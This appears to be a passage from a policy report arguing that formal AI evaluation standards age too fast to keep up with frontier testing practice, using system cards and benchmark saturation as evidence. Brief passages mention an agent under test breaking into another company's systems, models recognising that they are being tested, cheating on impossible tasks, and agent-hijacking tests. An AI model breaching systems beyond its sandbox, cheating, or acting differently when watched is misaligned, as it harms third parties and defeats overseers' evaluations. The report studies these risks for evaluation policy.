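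They suggested placing the taskforce in either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, both created by the AI Act. CEN has a permanent seat on the Forum, so a taskforce there would have a direct link to formal standards work. Both bodies are now active, but the Forum adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatory taskforce that discusses the code is a different kind of body, because the companies that have to follow the code sit on it.

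A taskforce that can change the rules quickly could do so while a developer is halfway through a long laboratory trial, so that the trial's design no longer complies. A notice period would help, but it would slow changes somewhat. The taskforce would also need members who know the latest methods but don't depend on developers for work or access, and there may not be many of them. Even so, a small independent group could reasonably decide when a benchmark has saturated, because that decision requires expertise and data more than the agreement of 30 countries.

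Others would rather speed up the formal process, as NIST is trying to do with zero drafts and the Commission with its proposed Standardisation Regulation. Formal standards have advantages that guidance lacks, including an open enquiry, a recognised vote and, in Europe, a possible presumption of conformity. Companies that sell in many countries also benefit from a single international text. If guidance keeps multiplying because standards are late, those companies may have to follow several overlapping documents.

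Faster drafting would still leave the text fixed after publication. Even at the four-year average the Commission hopes for, some question sets would become obsolete before the standard that named them was published. The emergency measures of October 2025 showed that the easiest steps to cut are also the ones that let outsiders correct a draft. A publicly available specification, which needs only a single eight-week ballot, would be a more promising shortcut for the network's rules on unseen questions and record-keeping. The references to NIST's first draft would have to be removed before the ballot.

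## The two speeds on one scale

To compare a standard with evaluation practice, we need to know how old the standard's content is. The content is already months old at publication, because the committee stops changing the text well before the standard comes out. Companies then keep using that text until a new edition appears.

### Content age and generations missed

Content age, the time since a standard's technical content was last open to substantive change, is highest on the day a new edition replaces the old one, when it equals

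A = F + W + D

F is the time from freezing the text to publication, W is the time from publication to the start of the revision, and D is the time from then until the new edition. If a method's useful life is L and the standard's content has age A, the standard is A/L generations behind. For example, if evaluators replace a method every two years and the standard's content is six years old, the standard is three generations behind.

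In the slow case, the text freezes a year before publication, the committee waits for the five-year review, and the revision takes three years. The content is 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 years old when the new edition replaces it. A year is a reasonable value for F because ISO's planning chart allows 13 months from the end of the committee's own drafting to publication. A committee that makes technical changes after the enquiry could reduce F to about six months.

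In the fast case, the committee starts revising on the day of publication and uses ISO's shortest track, which takes 18 months. The content is then 2.5 years old when it is replaced (1 + 0 + 1.5). This is optimistic. If the shortest track needs the same 13 months at the end as the longer ones, the committee has five months to write its draft, whereas three recent SC 42 projects took at least 21 months to reach the enquiry stage.

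The useful lives are rougher estimates. The 14 months for test items is the time FrontierMath Tier 4 took to go from launch to saturation. METR's time-horizon tasks lasted equally long, even with an expansion during that time. The three years for task formats is roughly the time from the first agentic test of GPT-4 to 2026, when automatically scored tasks were no longer enough to measure the best models. The ten years for principles is an assumption, since frontier evaluation is too young to confirm it.

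| What the standard fixes | Assumed useful life | Generations missed, slow case | Generations missed, fast case | Share of time in force when outdated, slow case | Share of time in force when outdated, fast case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test items | 14 months | 7.7 | 2.1 | 98% | 89% |
| Task formats | 3 years | 3.0 | 0.8 | 75% | 0% |
| Principles | 10 years | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns assume that the method was new when the committee froze the text. A question set that stays useful for 14 months then has two months left at publication. In the fast case, the edition stays in force for 18 months, 16 of them after the questions have stopped being useful.

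Faster revision therefore does little for test items. It cuts the generations missed from 7.7 to 2.1, but the test named in the standard is still worn out almost all the time. Even a committee that could write and publish a new edition within two months of the last one would only just keep up, because most of a test's useful life passes in the year between freezing and publication. Principles barely need faster revision, but formats benefit from it much more than test items do, since they are out of date three-quarters of the time under slow revision and never under fast revision.

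### A counterfactual standard from 2023

If national bodies had approved a project on frontier evaluation in January 2023, on the three-year track, the standard would have come out in January 2026. If the text had frozen a year earlier, as in the two cases above, its content would have dated from January 2025.

The proposal would have come two months before GPT-4, so it would probably have covered static question sets such as MMLU, plus some of HELM's extra measures, such as fairness.

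A committee that followed the field closely could have covered much more by January 2025. METR had published its first agentic tasks and its guidelines on elicitation, and RAND and OpenAI had run trials of written plans. The committee could have required all of these formats and listed GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified as current tests. A real committee would probably have covered less, as SC 42's later proposal on text-generating systems did.

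The standard would not have covered three developments from the year before its publication. METR introduced the time horizon, Anthropic used an uplift trial to help decide how to release Claude Opus 4, and researchers showed that models can often recognise a test when asked.

Naming a public question set in a standard would also have been risky. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose that it had trained the model on public test questions from ARC-AGI-1, an older version of the grid puzzles. It replaced the model's scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. An evaluator bound by a standard that named the public questions could not have made the same correction.

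OpenAI would have stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified within two months of the standard's publication. That same month, February 2026, Anthropic introduced new and harder tests of its safeguards, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. By December, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses instead of one, and METR had tried an uplift trial in which the comparison group used an older model.

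The most serious omission would probably have concerned security. A standard written in January 2025 might have called for running agents in an isolated environment. But its writers would not have seen an agent under test break into another company's systems, so they would have had less reason to require constant monitoring or a check for every route out. Evaluators could have followed the standard exactly and still been unprepared for what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

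The content would be 23 months old in December 2026, and on the slow timetable a new edition would replace it in January 2034. Some of it would still be sound, such as rules on hiding the final test questions or assigning people to trial groups at random. The named tests would be mostly useless for comparing frontier models, and an evaluator would have to look elsewhere for several precautions that agentic tasks now need.

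### Whether new methods replaced old ones

An old standard requires pointless work if evaluators have abandoned its methods. If they still use those methods but have added others, the standard requires too little.

The safety reports that developers publish with their models provide some evidence. The table compares OpenAI's report on GPT-4 with Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5.5.

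| Kind of evaluation | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static question sets | yes, including MMLU and professional exams | yes, including a virology test | very likely; both of the preceding Claude reports include them |
| Agentic tasks | one outside test of self-replication | yes | yes, in coding, computer use, cyber and AI research |
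| Human uplift trials | none | a trial of up to two days on written plans | none mentioned in the summary of biological risk |
| Attempts to draw out harmful behaviour | yes, by outside experts | yes | yes, including attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions |
| Systematic tests of the model's own conduct | no separate assessment | yes | yes, in almost 2,000 simulated scenarios |

Developers mostly added new kinds of evaluation to the ones they already used. GPT-4's exam results attracted a lot of attention in 2023, although Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026) that passing the bar exam is different from being a lawyer. In 2026, Anthropic still used question sets, but alongside tests that are closer to real work.

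Anthropic also added new variations of existing kinds of test for Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company broadened its tests of the model's conduct to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. An impossible task can show whether a model admits failure or cheats, which an evaluator cannot learn from an ordinary score.

Some evidence now comes from a company's own operations rather than from tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 relies partly on internal measures of the company's development speed to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research. These measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace. An outside body would find such measures hard to standardise, because only the company has the data and each company organises its research differently.

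The apparent absence of an uplift trial in 2026 is weak evidence that Anthropic had given them up. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still listed uplift trials among its sources of evidence. It said Anthropic may skip expensive methods for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the result is unlikely to change the risk assessment. Anthropic judged that the biological abilities of Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, for which it had recently reported human-run evaluations.

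Individual tests changed much faster than the kinds of evaluation. The Opus 5 report is dated 24 July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. In those 39 days, eight general capability tests disappeared from the section headings, including SWE-bench Verified, and five new ones appeared. CyScenarioBench, a cyber test that was new in July, was also gone. Not every missing test had become obsolete. One of the eight was the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a single contest, and Anthropic may have run others without giving them a heading. But if a committee had copied the July list into a standard, the list would no longer have matched Anthropic's practice before the committee could start a ballot.

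Developers may also keep running a test after it stops affecting their decisions. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic, when it released Opus 5.5, cautioned that differences in benchmark scores had become a less reliable guide to differences in real use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the autonomy tests for that model were fully saturated and that Anthropic was relying on general impressions instead. This is one critic's reading, but it is consistent with METR's difficulty in measuring the strongest models. A table that records only whether a developer ran each kind of test will therefore make evaluation practice look more stable than it was.

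Outside evaluators also investigated different questions from those a standard would usually cover. METR did not try to verify whether Opus 5.5 had crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An inspector checking compliance with a standard would need a clearer pass mark and probably more independence.

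Three reports from two companies cannot represent the whole field, and some of the differences between 2023 and 2025 may reflect the change of company. Still, they suggest that the three-year life in the calculation is best understood as the time a set of formats remains sufficient. The question sets required by an old standard would still be useful, but evaluators could follow the standard fully without testing the abilities that matter most. A committee could add the missing formats by amendment, but only twice before it needed a new edition.

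### Objections to the comparison

A committee may start the first review before the five-year limit, so the fast case assumes no wait. However, a revision that starts early can still take a long time. ISO and the IEC decided to revise ISO/IEC 25059 within months of publishing it, but the first edition was still current in July 2026. Its content was then between 37 and 45 months old, depending on how late the committee had changed the text, which already exceeded the 30 months in the fast case. The rules also allow much longer delays than the slow case assumes. A committee could confirm a standard after five years and then wait another 12 years before a three-year revision, which would make the content 21 years old at replacement.

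A more promising answer is to standardise principles and leave out anything that quickly goes out of date. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes a version of this in which general standards set out the process a provider must follow and the evidence it must produce. The provider would link each hazard to a safeguard and a test, report how much the results vary between runs, and decide in advance which changes to the system require a new evaluation. Separate profiles for sectors such as medicine or rail would set the pass marks. Providers would also have to periodically update their collections of simulated threats.

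Much of this could last ten years. Bisconti and Galisai's definition of reproducibility is especially useful for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. It requires the measured properties to stay stable when the evaluator varies the conditions in a controlled way, but it doesn't require identical outputs.

The pass marks are harder to handle. A health regulator may know how many missed diagnoses it can accept, but there is no comparable agreement on how much help with a biological attack is too much. Developers are still changing their own limits. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. If a standards committee put such limits in a frontier profile, the profile would age on the same timetable as any other standard. Without limits, two companies could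 draw opposite conclusions from the same test results and both comply.

Abdu and Jacobs would object to treating slowness mainly as a drawback. They note that in other technical fields, evaluators test products against standards that people have already debated, whereas in AI the tests tend to come first and take the place of agreed standards. Companies can then choose the tests that suit them. They want standards to precede evaluations, and they want experts in the relevant harms and the affected public to help set them. Content age doesn't measure the value of that debate, which may well justify several years of work on issues such as whose safety counts. Their argument supports slow deliberation over a test's purpose more than over the individual questions in it.

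Critics could also say that the 14-month figure comes from tests that saturated unusually fast. MMLU lasted about four years, and more than half of the benchmarks under two years old in the study by Akhtar and colleagues had not yet saturated. With a four-year life, a question set misses 2.3 generations in the slow case and 0.6 in the fast one. The critics would therefore be right to reject any claim that a standard can never name a test. A committee that revised its standard every 18 months could name tests if it picked ones as durable as MMLU.

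A standards body would have to recognise long-lasting tests in advance, but low starting scores don't reliably predict how long a test will last. Naming a test in a standard would also give every developer a reason to train for it, which could shorten its useful life. In the slow case, even a well-chosen test would fail because it would have to last nine years, more than twice as long as MMLU did.

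The pace of 2022 to 2026 may not continue. Exame reports that Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of its most powerful models so that safety practices stay ahead of them. If progress slowed enough to double the useful life of test items to 28 months, the slow case would still miss 3.9 generations and the fast case 1.1. Progress would have to slow much more before a committee on the usual timetable could keep up, and questions would still leak into training data in the meantime.

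Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s, and suggest benchmarks that add new questions every month. A standard could require evaluators to use such a benchmark, but the committee would have to trust whoever writes the questions because it could not vote on each month's set.

A saturated test can still be useful for weaker models. If a model fails at a task easier than a real attack, an evaluator has good reason to think the model could not carry out the attack alone. A standard could therefore keep an old test as a first filter, clear the models that score low, and require further evaluation of the rest. This would save smaller developers a lot of money. Contamination would at worst send a weak model for unnecessary tests, but poor elicitation could clear a model that needed further evaluation.

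An evaluation used as a filter stops helping once a model passes it. In July 2026, Anthropic found that a version of Claude Opus 5 with its safeguards removed was well below the ability needed to run a covert influence campaign on its own. Less than six weeks later, a similar version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. To find out how dangerous the stronger model was, Anthropic would need a harder test or one with real people.
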